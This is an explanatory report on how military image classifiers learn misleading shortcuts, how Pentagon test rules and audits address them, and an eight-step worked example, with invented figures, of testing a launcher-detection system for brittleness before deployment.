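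The other event was a talk in Los Angeles that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin described in a 2013 email, about half a century later. By his account, the speaker showed a network that detected tanks. Fredkin, who was in the audience, told the speaker that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy one, and suggested that the network had learned only the difference in brightness. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this.

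Gwern theorizes that the speaker was presenting Kanal and Randall's work, and that people who repeated Fredkin's question gradually turned it into a finding. This is plausible, but Fredkin doesn't name the speaker in his email, and he was recalling an event from 50 years before. Gwern also can't rule out some other project that is still secret. In a separate search, described in *Detecting Tanks*, jefftk found a set of tank images that looked like a possible source, but rejected it because the 1992 version of the story is older. The story is therefore only an illustration, like the contractor's tank pictures, and not evidence about military AI.

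Gwern also argues that the story exaggerates the danger. Developers now routinely vary the brightness of training pictures and start from networks trained on millions of varied images, so a modern network would be unlikely to learn to rely on overall brightness. That seems right, but the argument is weaker for subtler clues, since pretrained networks have learned to identify vehicles from the surrounding ground in radar images. Gwern also says that if the problem were common, people could name many fielded systems it had ruined instead of relying on a legend. The public military record contains no proven example, which supports Gwern's point, though few details of fielded systems are public.

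Researchers who want a true example of a classifier learning a shortcut can cite the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose first-hand account Gwern quotes. Dietterich's team photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to tell the classes apart by the bubbles. A heat map exposed the mistake, and Dietterich advised randomizing the order of the photographs. His account gives no figures.

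### Failures with other causes

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Air Force Times. Public reporting suggests the school was targeted because of outdated records, though members of Congress asked whether AI had identified it as a target.

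Officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to people briefed on a preliminary military investigation (The New York Times, 2026). The school building had once belonged to an adjacent military base. By 2016 it had its own fence and public entrances, a painted sports field and blue and pink walls, according to Just Security. An analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

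None of these accounts describes a vision model mistaking a school for a base. The military used Maven and the language model Claude to suggest and rank targets in the campaign, so software may have helped pass along the faulty record, but public reports do not establish whether it did. Even a perfect image classifier would not have prevented the strike if nobody used it to check the coordinates. The remedy is to update and connect the records. Some targeting experts hope that automated checks against public maps would catch such errors. If they are right, more AI might have helped.

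In a 2025 Air Force experiment, AI tools produced ten attack plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). One flaw was a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who described the results, said developers had only two weeks and could not build in every relevant factor. His account suggests that the flawed plans resulted more from missing information than from a misleading clue, but the Air Force published neither an error rate nor an analysis of the causes.

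### Why the public record is thin and skewed

Most field results are secret. Project Maven has been exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests for years, and its budget is classified, according to Kraus. Even the companies that supply the models cannot see everything the military does with them on classified networks. Testers may also have nothing to compare the results with. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's team struggled to judge its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

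The reports that become public are not a fair sample. A general might describe a dramatic failure as a warning, and a journalist will find it more interesting than a routine success. Suppose that 10 of 200 trials go badly, and that the public hears about half of the bad ones but only 2 percent of the others. The public would then hear about five failures and about four successes, so more than half of the public reports would describe failures, although only 5 percent of the trials failed.

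Public reports can also be biased toward success, because program offices and contractors like to announce good results and classification can keep bad ones secret. Kraus raises the possibility that officials sometimes gave Manson a curated view of Maven, though Kraus also praises the book's neutrality. Nobody outside the military can tell which bias is larger, so counting public stories can't show how often fielded systems fail.

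### What an enemy could do with a shortcut

Governments also have a good reason to keep weaknesses secret, because an enemy who learned which clue a system used could make misleading cases far more common than they were in the test. The classifier described earlier, which scored about 95 percent overall, would drop to 20 percent if every picture were a conflict case. Operators might not notice the drop if the classifier's confidence stayed high.

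An opponent may be able to defeat a system without inside knowledge. The Marines found ways past the DARPA system within a day, and Scharre worries most that people in war keep adapting. Secrecy therefore offers limited protection, especially where anyone could guess the clue the system relies on from the places and seasons in which an army trains.

Secrecy also makes public scrutiny harder. Manson argues in the interview with Bateman that people cannot judge whether the military is adopting AI too fast without concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it isn't. An agency could help the public judge this without naming the clue that caused the errors, by publishing how many images it tested, how well people did on the same images and how far accuracy fell at a new site.

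## Official test rules and audits of how they are followed

Most military test results are secret, but many of the rules for producing them are public, and so are audits of the offices that enforce those rules. These documents show whether the rules require testers to look for a clue like the contractor's sand, and how many people the offices have left to check that the rules are followed.

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, which took effect on December 9, 2024. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the armed services' operational tests, wrote it. The manual applies to AI systems that the department buys by any route, including secret ones, and focuses on supervised learning. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. The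 manual would therefore cover the tank classifier but not a language model that ranks targets.

### Four kinds of dataset

Developers usually divide their data into three parts. The manual adds a fourth, which testers keep to themselves.

| Dataset | Source of the examples | Can the developer see it? | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Real data, synthetic data or both | Yes | Teach the model |
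| Validation | Same population as the training data | Yes | Check learning and adjust settings |
| Test | May be the same population again | Yes | Measure the finished model |
| Independent test | Realistic military scenarios, with no example from the other three sets | No | Measure performance in operational use |

The first three sets could all come from the contractor's desert proving ground and green depot, so only the fourth could reveal that the classifier relies on sand. The fourth set must include examples that resemble the training data as well as unfamiliar ones, and testers should enlarge it over time. The manual also requires the set to allow for "spurious or erroneous inputs", but this seems to mean faulty data, such as a corrupted picture, rather than spurious correlations.

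### Whether the manual would catch the tank classifier

An evaluator who followed the manual would have to include pictures that differ from the contractor's, but could choose how they differ. Snow, evening light or a new camera would qualify, and a second desert range might too. The evaluator could therefore follow the manual without including any pictures of tanks on grass.

The requirement that the set represent real operations helps more. If the army expects to fight in green countryside, the set has to include pictures of tanks there. To meet this requirement, someone has to predict where the army will fight and obtain pictures of the right vehicles in such places, which is hard when the vehicles are the enemy's.

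A test that includes conflict cases can still produce a reassuring average if those cases are rare, as the earlier calculation of overall accuracy showed. The manual sets no minimum share for unfamiliar examples and doesn't explicitly require a separate score for them. But it requires evidence of performance across the full range of operating conditions, which a careful tester would interpret as requiring separate scores.

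Testers must also define what makes a test adequate, and the manual suggests two kinds of measure. The first measures how much the test data differ from the training data. The second checks whether features occur together in the test data as they do in the operating environment. The second kind is much more likely to expose a shortcut, as three possible tests of the contractor's classifier show. These examples assume that the classifier uses only the ground and always recognizes it.

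| Test set | Tanks on sand | Tanks on grass | Trucks on sand | Trucks on grass | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Balanced | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Reversed | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

All three sets are half tanks and half trucks, and half sand and half grass. A measure that compared those shares one at a time would show no difference between the sets, even though accuracy on them ranges from 100 percent to zero. A measure can also detect a large difference that doesn't matter here, such as evening light at the same two sites.

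The manual offers both measures only as examples, so a tester can comply without using either. Combinatorial testing, which the manual defines as systematically testing all interactions of a system's inputs, is also optional and appears in a list of suitable methods. It would require pictures of tanks on grass only if the tester had thought to list the ground as an input along with the vehicle.

Perhaps the most useful requirement is that test plans describe how the training and validation data relate to the test data, including where each came from and which operating conditions each covers. In the contractor's case, this would reveal that every tank picture came from one desert site, provided that the plan listed sources separately for each label. If the plan listed sources only for the whole collection, the data would look reasonably varied because they came from two sites with different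 landscapes.

Testers can't write such a plan without the developer's records, and the manual makes the program manager responsible for getting them. Test organizations are supposed to advise on contract terms that give them access to the training data, trained parameters and training methods. The program manager must also work with those organizations to establish a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test sets. The program manager's plan for the system after fielding must state what will trigger a new test. Test planning must also allow for the fact that training twice on the same data can produce different models, the problem D'Amour and colleagues measured.

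The manual therefore lets testers demand everything they need to expose the shortcut, but they could comply with every clause and still miss it if they didn't suspect that the model was relying on the ground.

### A weaker kind of independence

The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, which contractors and the government do earlier, while they can still change the design. It also recommends independent test sets, but describes a common and much less demanding way to make them. The developer sets aside part of the training data and divides it into a test set for its own use and one or more sets for outside testers. The testers' pictures are independent in the sense that the developer doesn't train on them, but they still come from the same desert and depot as the training pictures.

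The guidebook's advice to check that the portions are "statistically similar" is sound, because a random split of a small collection can be lopsided. If the contractor had only 100 pictures, half of them tanks, and set aside ten at random, there would be about a 9 percent chance that at least eight of the ten showed the same kind of vehicle. Comparing the portions would reveal the imbalance.

The check doesn't help with a correlation that appears in both portions. The more alike the portions are, the more exactly the test reproduces the correlation. Another question in the guidebook, whether the model did substantially worse on the test data than on the training and validation data, has the same weakness. For a classifier that relies on sand, the correct answer would be no, which would give false reassurance.

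The guidebook's advice on synthetic data could lead testers to reject images made to correct a shortcut. It recommends comparing synthetic data with real data using principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a dataset, and it treats a very different result as a sign of a flaw in the synthetic data. If the contractor generated pictures of tanks on grass to break the link between tanks and sand, those pictures would differ from the real ones because they lacked that link.

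Other passages reduce the problem. The closest to the tank case concerns data validation, where testers are to check how often categories and situations occur, and how often they occur together, compared with the mission. Someone who did this for vehicles and ground would find the missing tanks on grass before anyone trained a model. The guidebook also recommends that:

- the test portions be at least as diverse as the data used for training and validation;
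- test professionals take part in dividing the data;
- testers ask for which other missions the dataset would be suitable, and whether performance falls gradually or suddenly at the edges.

Its list of questions includes whether testers have adequately characterized brittleness, and whether they have tried explanation methods or metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect. For example, replacing the sand under a tank with grass should leave the answer unchanged.

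These guidebook passages are easier to skip than the manual's requirements. The guidebook notes that not every question will matter for every program, and that no official guidance yet existed on how to meet the department's requirements for validating data. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explains that test policies require a course of action, while test guidance is generally optional. The manual is policy, and the operational test office must approve any exception for programs on its oversight list.

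### Cuts at the operational test office

Congress created that office in 1983. The armed services run their own operational tests, and the office reviews their plans and writes a separate assessment of the results. By law, the office must approve the operational test plans for major programs.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. Reported staffing figures differ because they count different things. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* reported a reduction from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts civilian positions, which fell from 126 (106 of them filled) to 30. Tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) show 45 authorized civilian positions by January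 2026. GAO's figure excludes service members, so its match with Defense One's total of 45 is a coincidence.

In his memo, Hegseth described the eliminated functions as redundant, non-essential or not required by law, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year. He also argued that the change would get weapons to troops faster. Senator Elizabeth Warren said it would "gut" the office. In Defense One, a former senior defense official said a smaller office was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services do the testing. The official thought a change in test standards would be more serious.

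The former official's argument is reasonable for faults that a service's own test can reveal, such as an engine that overheats. It is weaker when the training and test data share a correlation. A service that chooses the test sites, supplies the training pictures and writes the first evaluation may not notice that all three have the same gap. A second reader who had no part in those choices is more likely to notice, given the time and expertise.

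According to GAO, the office's remaining staff have less of both. The office's action officers, who assess individual programs, told auditors they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also lost two directorates, one of which handled policy and emerging technologies.

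The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The staff shrank proportionally more, so the number of programs per authorized civilian position rose from about 2.1 before the cut (265 ÷ 126) to 3.8 after the partial recovery (173 ÷ 45). This is a rough measure of workload, since some of those positions are administrative and it leaves out military staff and contractors.

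Many newer programs were never on the list. Defense News reports that in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 active efforts on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster Pentagon purchasing route. Action officers worried that the services could use this route to avoid some testing. The manual still applies to AI systems bought this way, but the office would be less likely to notice if a program ignored it.

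GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. Its warning rests largely on interviews with action officers, who know the work best but also have an interest in defending their office. The lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring, because the audit ended only about a year after the cuts, and a shared correlation may stay hidden until a system is used in new conditions.

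GAO's December 2025 report compared the test policies themselves with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models of the product, and collecting feedback from users throughout. The policies for major programs and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely left these practices out. The department agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

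Involving testers early is the practice most likely to prevent a classifier from learning a shortcut. A tester who joined the tank program before the camera crew set out could ask the crew to photograph trucks at the proving ground, which would be an easy change at that stage. The other practices would help less, since a program could test its classifier every week on new pictures and still miss the shortcut if the pictures came from the same two sites.

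### The case for speed

Slow testing leaves troops fighting with older equipment for longer. In June 2025, GAO found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, up from ten years for a similar group in 2019. A classifier that took 12 years to arrive could have to identify vehicles that did not exist when its developer collected the pictures. Hegseth has described the aim as accepting more risk in buying weapons to reduce the risk in war.

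GAO says that the problems found in testing, which program officials often blame for delays, usually began earlier, with unrealistic plans. If so, cutting tests would hide many of these problems without removing their causes.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy pushes for faster adoption of AI. It calls for an "AI first" force, sets new timelines and directs the department to measure how new AI tools affect missions, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). It also set a goal of adopting new models within 30 days and created a board that can waive requirements. In a speech that January, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger to national security than "imperfect alignment", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

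The 30-day goal need not conflict with independent testing. Collecting and labeling the pictures is most of the work. Once testers have a good set, they can quickly run a new version of a classifier on it, and the manual calls for automating as much as possible. The conflict is sharper for the first system of its kind, when nobody has a suitable test set yet. Waivers could matter more than the deadline, because the rules on independent test sets come from a department manual and not directly from a statute.

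Fielding a system early can also provide training images that no proving ground could. Project Maven did badly in Ukraine at first and began to improve after its vendors retrained it on local images. This is the best argument for fielding a system before testers know all its weaknesses, but it holds only if someone keeps checking the system's answers and can correct it in time.

### GAO's survey of ten AI projects

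For its October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about how their projects handle such checks. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and covered the Army, Navy, Air Force and several intelligence and special-operations organizations, among others. Each answered for one AI project, and the projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents.

The survey asked about the department's six Responsible AI tenets, set out in a 2021 memo, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told KJZZ that the memo shows what the department wants but is not a formal instruction. A project team could therefore neglect the tenets without breaking a binding rule such as Manual 5000.101.

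EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these results:

| Question | Answers from the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 didn't know |
| Has the office identified risks in operational use? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Do any of the project's requirements match the tenets? | 4 said none did |
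| Has the organization set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | 9 yes |

Some of these answers are hard to interpret. Every new system has risks, and a team that has found some may have tested more thoroughly than a team that has found none, though news stories can make the six projects with identified risks sound like the bad ones. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying because early fielding depends on monitoring, but some of the projects were at an early stage, when a team might not yet have planned for it.

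The ten projects are also a small part of the 378 the department had counted by February 2026, and GAO cautions against generalizing from them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be compatible with a true share of such answers anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The survey measures procedure, and a project that follows good procedures can still have a bad model. The contractor's tank program could have an oversight board, a list of risks, matching requirements and a monitoring plan, and its classifier could still label every truck on sand a tank. A program with poor records might have a classifier that recognizes hulls. An audit can establish whether a test took place, who held the data and whether anyone followed up, but auditors would need the classifier's results on grass to learn whether it works there.

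GAO also found that few people were available to improve the procedures. The department's Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include testing and monitoring, had filled three of its ten authorized positions by February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. A council where the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither as of October 22.

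The Air Force gave the answer most relevant to shared correlations. It said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. If that includes the training data, testers can't make the comparison the manual requires and would have to guess which conditions the model had never seen.

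A contract can require a company to hand over those records, but only if the people who write it know to ask for them. In a separate review of how agencies buy AI, GAO reported that policies at the Department of Defense and three other agencies did not require officials to collect lessons from their purchases. GAO's examples of what agencies could share include contract terms on data rights and testing.

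## How a program manager can test for brittleness before deployment

A program manager can look for a shared correlation in eight steps, from the contract to a field trial. The early steps use only the vendor's existing pictures and records, so the manager can reject a bad system before anyone pays for test flights.

Suppose an army wants software that tells missile launchers from cargo trucks in drone pictures. The vendor has 10,000 pictures of each and reports 95 percent accuracy on a random tenth that it held back. The army expects to use the software in desert, grassland, forest and towns. (The program and all its figures are invented.)

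The steps put into practice four recommendations from *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report mentioned earlier:

- build a large and varied test set that resembles the data expected in use;
- keep the test data separate from the data used for design;
- measure how accuracy changes when testers slightly alter the inputs;
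- measure accuracy on data that differ from the training data, such as pictures from a new sensor.

Testing on different data is most likely to expose a shortcut, but the manager still has to decide which differences to test. Steps 2 to 4 help the manager find them.

### Step 1: Write access, sealed tests and conditions of use into the contract

The contract should list the conditions in which the software must work. Here they are the four backgrounds, three camera angles (shallow, medium and steep) and two kinds of weather (clear and rain). Without such a list, a vendor whose software fails in forests can reply that the contract didn't require it to work there.

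The vendor should also hand over a record of each training picture's label, place, date, camera, angle and weather. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems suggests involving testers as early as the first requests for information from industry. Testers can estimate how much time and money the program would lose without the data.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory describes two ways to run the sealed test. In the first, the vendor delivers a working copy of the model and the evaluator runs it in private, so the vendor doesn't see the pictures. In the second, the evaluator sends the vendor unlabeled pictures and scores the answers, but the vendor could label the pictures by hand.

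The laboratory also wants vendors to predict their score on the sealed test, because a score far below the prediction suggests overfitting. Asking for a separate prediction for each background is a better check for shortcuts, because the vendor must then predict the score for launchers in forests.

Before seeing any results, the manager should also decide which ones would stop or restrict the purchase. In this program, the vendor agrees to deliver the records and a working model, and to run extra training tests while an evaluator watches.

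### Step 2: Compare the labels with the records

Once the records exist, an analyst can count the labels at each site in minutes.

| Site | Launcher pictures | Truck pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Desert range | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| Grassland depot | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Forest camp | 500 | 1,000 |
| Coastal town | 500 | 1,000 |

A rule that labels every picture from the desert range "launcher" and every other picture "truck" would be right for 17,000 of the 20,000 pictures, or 85 percent, without using the images. Guessing would score 50 percent. This rule is a very simple metadata-only model, which predicts the label from the records alone. To use the date, camera, angle and weather as well, the analyst can train a small decision tree on most of the records and test it on the rest.

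The records should include details that people can't see in a picture. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) reports that vision models pick up traces of image compression, sharpening, focal length and camera model. The models become more sensitive to these traces when they correlate more strongly with the subject. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) points out that even image height and width could be clues in a collection of skin pictures, because they can reveal the camera or clinic.

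Some clues in the records are harmless. *Data AUDIT* (2023) counts an attribute as a potential shortcut only if it is related to the label and a model can learn to detect it from the images. For example, the drone pilot's name might predict the label well, but a model can't use it if nothing in the images reveals who was flying.

A model with a moderate score on this check may still ignore the evidence. In *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, Shao (2026) constructed a question-answering benchmark on which a metadata check gave a moderate score of 0.643, yet shuffling the supporting evidence between questions did not change the outputs. Shao therefore recommends pairing metadata checks with tests that change the evidence, such as the one in step 4.

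In this program, the site alone gives 85 percent accuracy, which doesn't fully explain the vendor's 95 percent but is too high to ignore. The manager lets the work continue and asks the vendor for the price of new flights over trucks in the desert and launchers on grassland.

### Step 3: Hold out whole sites, cameras and days

The vendor tested its model on a random tenth of its pictures, which came from the same four sites as the training pictures. A harder test is to leave out every picture from one site, retrain the model on the other three, and test it on the missing site. This takes computing time but no new pictures. MIT Lincoln Laboratory mentions this kind of cross-validation, in which developers hold out whole categories.

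When the vendor retrains the model without data from the forest camp, the model identifies 950 of the 1,000 trucks there but only 290 of the 500 launchers. Overall accuracy is 83 percent, but accuracy on launchers is only 58 percent.

Some of that loss might come from having fewer training pictures. As a control, the vendor removes 500 launcher pictures and 1,000 truck pictures at random and trains again. This model still scores 95 percent on the random tenth, so the loss comes more from leaving out the forest than from having fewer pictures. The control is even more important when the vendor leaves out the desert range, which supplied 80 percent of the launcher pictures.

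The vendor should repeat the test for each camera and each collection day, since pictures from one day can share a clue, such as the bubbles in the insect photographs. If each site had its own camera, these tests can't separate the effect of the camera from that of the site. To do that, someone would have to fly two cameras over the same place.

Given the forest result, the manager cannot approve the system for use in forests on the vendor's evidence alone. The manager continues testing because new pictures might show that the problem is smaller than it first appeared or that the vendor can fix it.

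### Step 4: Remove and replace parts of the picture

The vendor trains two copies of the model. The copy trained on pictures with the vehicles blacked out scores 84 percent, and the copy trained on pictures that show only the vehicles scores 93 percent. As in the radar experiments, a high background-only score proves that the background contains a clue, but not that the delivered model uses it.

The evaluator therefore changes the ground in the pictures and checks whether the delivered model's answers change. The evaluator cuts 200 launchers out of desert pictures that the model got right and pastes them onto forest. The model now labels 60 of them as trucks. Because pasting can leave artificial edges, the evaluator also pastes the same launchers onto other patches of desert. This changes only four answers, so the edges explain little of the effect. Mismatched lighting might explain some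 of it, but the model almost certainly relies on the ground.

At this stage, testers can also draw robustness curves, which plot accuracy as they add more blur, noise or rotation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory prefers a model whose accuracy declines gradually, even if it scores slightly lower on unaltered pictures. It recommends trying both random alterations and those most likely to fool the particular model. Curves for random blur and noise show how accurate a model is on poor images, but they may not reveal a shortcut, because a model that relies on sand can still recognize it when it is blurred.

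### Step 5: Build a test set that crosses vehicles with conditions

The evaluator's own test set should contain equal numbers of trucks and launchers in every condition. Trucks then make up half of the desert pictures and launchers half of the grassland pictures, though both combinations are rare in the vendor's set.

Four backgrounds, three angles and two kinds of weather make 24 conditions. If the army can't afford to test them all, 12 are enough to cover every pair of settings, such as forest with rain or rain with a steep angle. Twelve is the minimum because there are 12 pairs of background and angle, and each condition includes only one of them. The table gives the weather for each flight.

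| Background | Shallow angle | Medium angle | Steep angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | Clear | Rain | Clear |
| Grassland | Rain | Clear | Rain |
| Forest | Clear | Rain | Clear |
| Town | Rain | Clear | Rain |

Software testers call such a plan a covering array. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page by Rick Kuhn's group at the US standards agency, explains why it works: in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures, and nearly all failures involved no more than six. NIST also warns that testing pairs of factors is not enough. The plan above has no flight over forest at a steep angle in rain, so it would miss a fault that occurs only when all three conditions are present.

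Testing one change at a time can miss failures that appear when changes are combined. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about photographs. They altered each photograph in 20 ways (with blur, for example) and each question in 20 ways (with typing errors, for example), and tried all 400 pairings of a photograph change with a question change. For two Qwen models, 26 to 29 percent of the questions that passed under each change alone failed under at least one pairing.

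The study also compared ways of choosing 25 combinations of settings to test. Sets that covered every pair of settings found 53 to 57 percent of the vulnerable questions, compared with about 43 percent for random choice. Starting with the most severe changes found 65 to 68 percent, and starting with combinations that had made other models fail found about 80 percent. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so these percentages may not carry over to other models. But a manager can apply the same idea by starting test flights in conditions where an earlier version or a rival product failed.

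### Measuring what the training data cover

Combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid combinations of settings that appear at least once in a dataset. With two vehicles, four backgrounds, three angles and two kinds of weather, there are 44 possible pairs of settings. If the vendor had never flown in rain, nine pairs would be missing and coverage would be 35 ÷ 44, or 80 percent, even though the dataset would lack half of the 24 combinations of background, angle and weather.

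Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted coverage to measure the share of combinations in one dataset, such as pictures from the field, that are missing from another, such as the training set. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tried this measure on a network trained on upright handwritten digits. They described each digit by four simple factors and rotated the test digits by 45 degrees. The network correctly identified 49 percent of the test digits whose pairs of factor values had all appeared in training, but 18 percent of those with at least one new pair.

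The method depends on choosing the right factors. In early experiments, Cody and colleagues found no link between coverage and errors when they left out the one factor that changed with rotation. Similarly, if nobody records the type of ground, measuring coverage won't reveal a link between launchers and sand.

Coverage also doesn't measure how often a combination appears. The vendor's pictures include both vehicles at all four sites, so they cover every pair of vehicle and site, even though the desert range has eight launcher pictures for each truck picture. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that frequency matters more for AI than for ordinary software. One test can expose many software faults, but a model learns from repetition, and a single example may not influence it. They measure how often each combination occurs. In their pilot study, adding more data did not always remove the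 effects of an imbalance.

### How many trials each condition needs

A model with a true accuracy of 90 percent would get 29 independent trials in a row right only 4.7 percent of the time (0.9²⁹). So 29 correct answers out of 29 support a claim of at least 90 percent accuracy at 95 percent confidence. A claim of at least 95 percent takes 59 correct answers out of 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8 percent.

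Rules that allow no errors are simple but reject many good models. The table shows how often a model would pass if its true accuracy were 95 or 99 percent.

| Rule | Accuracy supported | A 95% model passes | A 99% model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 trials, no errors | At least 90% | 23% | 75% |
| 46 trials, up to 1 error | At least 90% | 32% | 92% |
| 59 trials, no errors | At least 95% | 5% | 55% |
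| 50 trials, up to 5 errors | At least 80% | 96% | Almost always |

The army decides that it can tolerate 80 percent accuracy in the worst conditions and chooses the last rule. Two vehicles in 12 conditions make 24 groups of 50 trials each, so the test needs 1,200 trials. Even a model with 95 percent accuracy everywhere would fail at least one group about 60 percent of the time by chance. The manager therefore allows each failed group one retest with new trials. This cuts the risk of failing such a model to about 3 percent, but a group with a true accuracy of 80 percent now has a 9 percent chance of passing instead of 5 percent.

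These calculations assume independent trials, and near-duplicate pictures are not independent. A drone that circles a launcher for ten seconds may record 300 frames, and a model that is wrong about one frame will probably be wrong about the next. Statisticians estimate the number of independent trials that such frames are worth as

n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number from each pass and r is the correlation between errors in the same pass. If r is 0.9, 59 frames from one pass are worth 59 ÷ 53.2, or about 1.1 trials. Wan and Wang dealt with a similar problem by keeping all the questions and altered versions that came from one photograph together when they calculated their margins of error.

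The evaluator should count each pass over a vehicle as one trial and move the vehicle between passes. The test also needs several launchers, because fifty passes over the same one would mostly show how well the model recognizes that launcher.

### Step 6: Report every condition and the worst one

The table gives the results for each background. In this example, angle and weather made little difference.

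| Background | Launchers identified | Trucks identified |
|---|---|---|
| Desert | 99% | 74% |
| Grassland | 72% | 99% |
| Forest | 66% | 97% |
| Town | 90% | 94% |

The eight results average 86 percent, and the worst is 66 percent. If the evaluator weights them by the number of pictures the vendor had of each vehicle at each site, the average is exactly 95 percent, so the vendor's figure was accurate for its own pictures.

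The separate results also suggest a cause, since the model does best on launchers in the desert and trucks on grassland, the two combinations that make up most of the training pictures.

An operator also needs to know how often a launcher alert is right. If the desert contained 50 trucks for every launcher, the software would mark 13 trucks as launchers for each launcher it found, so only about 7 percent of its alerts would be correct.

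Nine of the 24 groups fail, each with at least 13 errors in 50 trials, and the retests don't change this. The manager stops the purchase of this version. The vendor sees the table but not the test pictures. It photographs trucks in the desert and launchers on grassland and in forest, and then retrains the model.

The evaluator tests the retrained model on new passes, because MIT Lincoln Laboratory advises varying the test set between rounds. The retrained model identifies at least 93 percent of vehicles everywhere except in forest, where it identifies 82 percent of launchers. The three groups of forest launchers fail again, with nine errors each.

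The laboratory would allow a looser requirement on data that differ greatly from the training data. That is reasonable for comparing models, but the minimum for fielding one should depend on the harm an error would do. For example, misidentifying a launcher is just as dangerous in a forest the vendor never photographed.

### Step 7: Check confidence and the ability to decline

The army plans to show operators only answers with at least 90 percent confidence and to send the rest to an analyst. A model's confidence can stay high when the clues it uses are no longer reliable, so the evaluator checks this cutoff separately in each condition.

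| 150 passes over launchers in forest | Answers shown | Correct among those shown |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 120 | 84 (70%) |
| Second version | 100 | 94 (94%) |

The cutoff hardly helped the first version, which got 66 percent of all these launchers right. It worked much better for the second, although an analyst must examine a third of the pictures. The evaluator should report both columns, because a system that declined every picture would make no errors but would be useless. The vendor must not adjust the cutoff on these pictures, because that would turn them into training data.

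The test should also include vehicles that were not in the training data. In Shaya's radar experiments, when vehicles missing from the library were imaged at a distant angle, networks labeled most of the images as vehicles in the library. In this test, the evaluator flies 50 passes over mobile cranes, which resemble launchers. On 31 of the passes, the second version labels the cranes as launchers with high confidence. The manager therefore requires an analyst to confirm every launcher alert.

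### Step 8: Run a field trial, then set limits

Typical operators now search for vehicles in live drone pictures, half the time with the software and half without, to see whether it helps. An opposing team hides launchers and tries to disguise trucks as launchers. This team should have several days to experiment with the software before the test, as a real enemy might. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends adversarial testing.

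Some launchers should also be parked normally. Without that comparison, which is missing from the story of the Marines and the cardboard box, a low score might mean that the system never worked. In this trial, operators identify 46 of 50 normally parked launchers with the software and 39 without it. When the opposing team hides the launchers, the operators identify 28 of 50 with the software. The opposing team also finds that sand-colored sheets under trucks cause false alerts.

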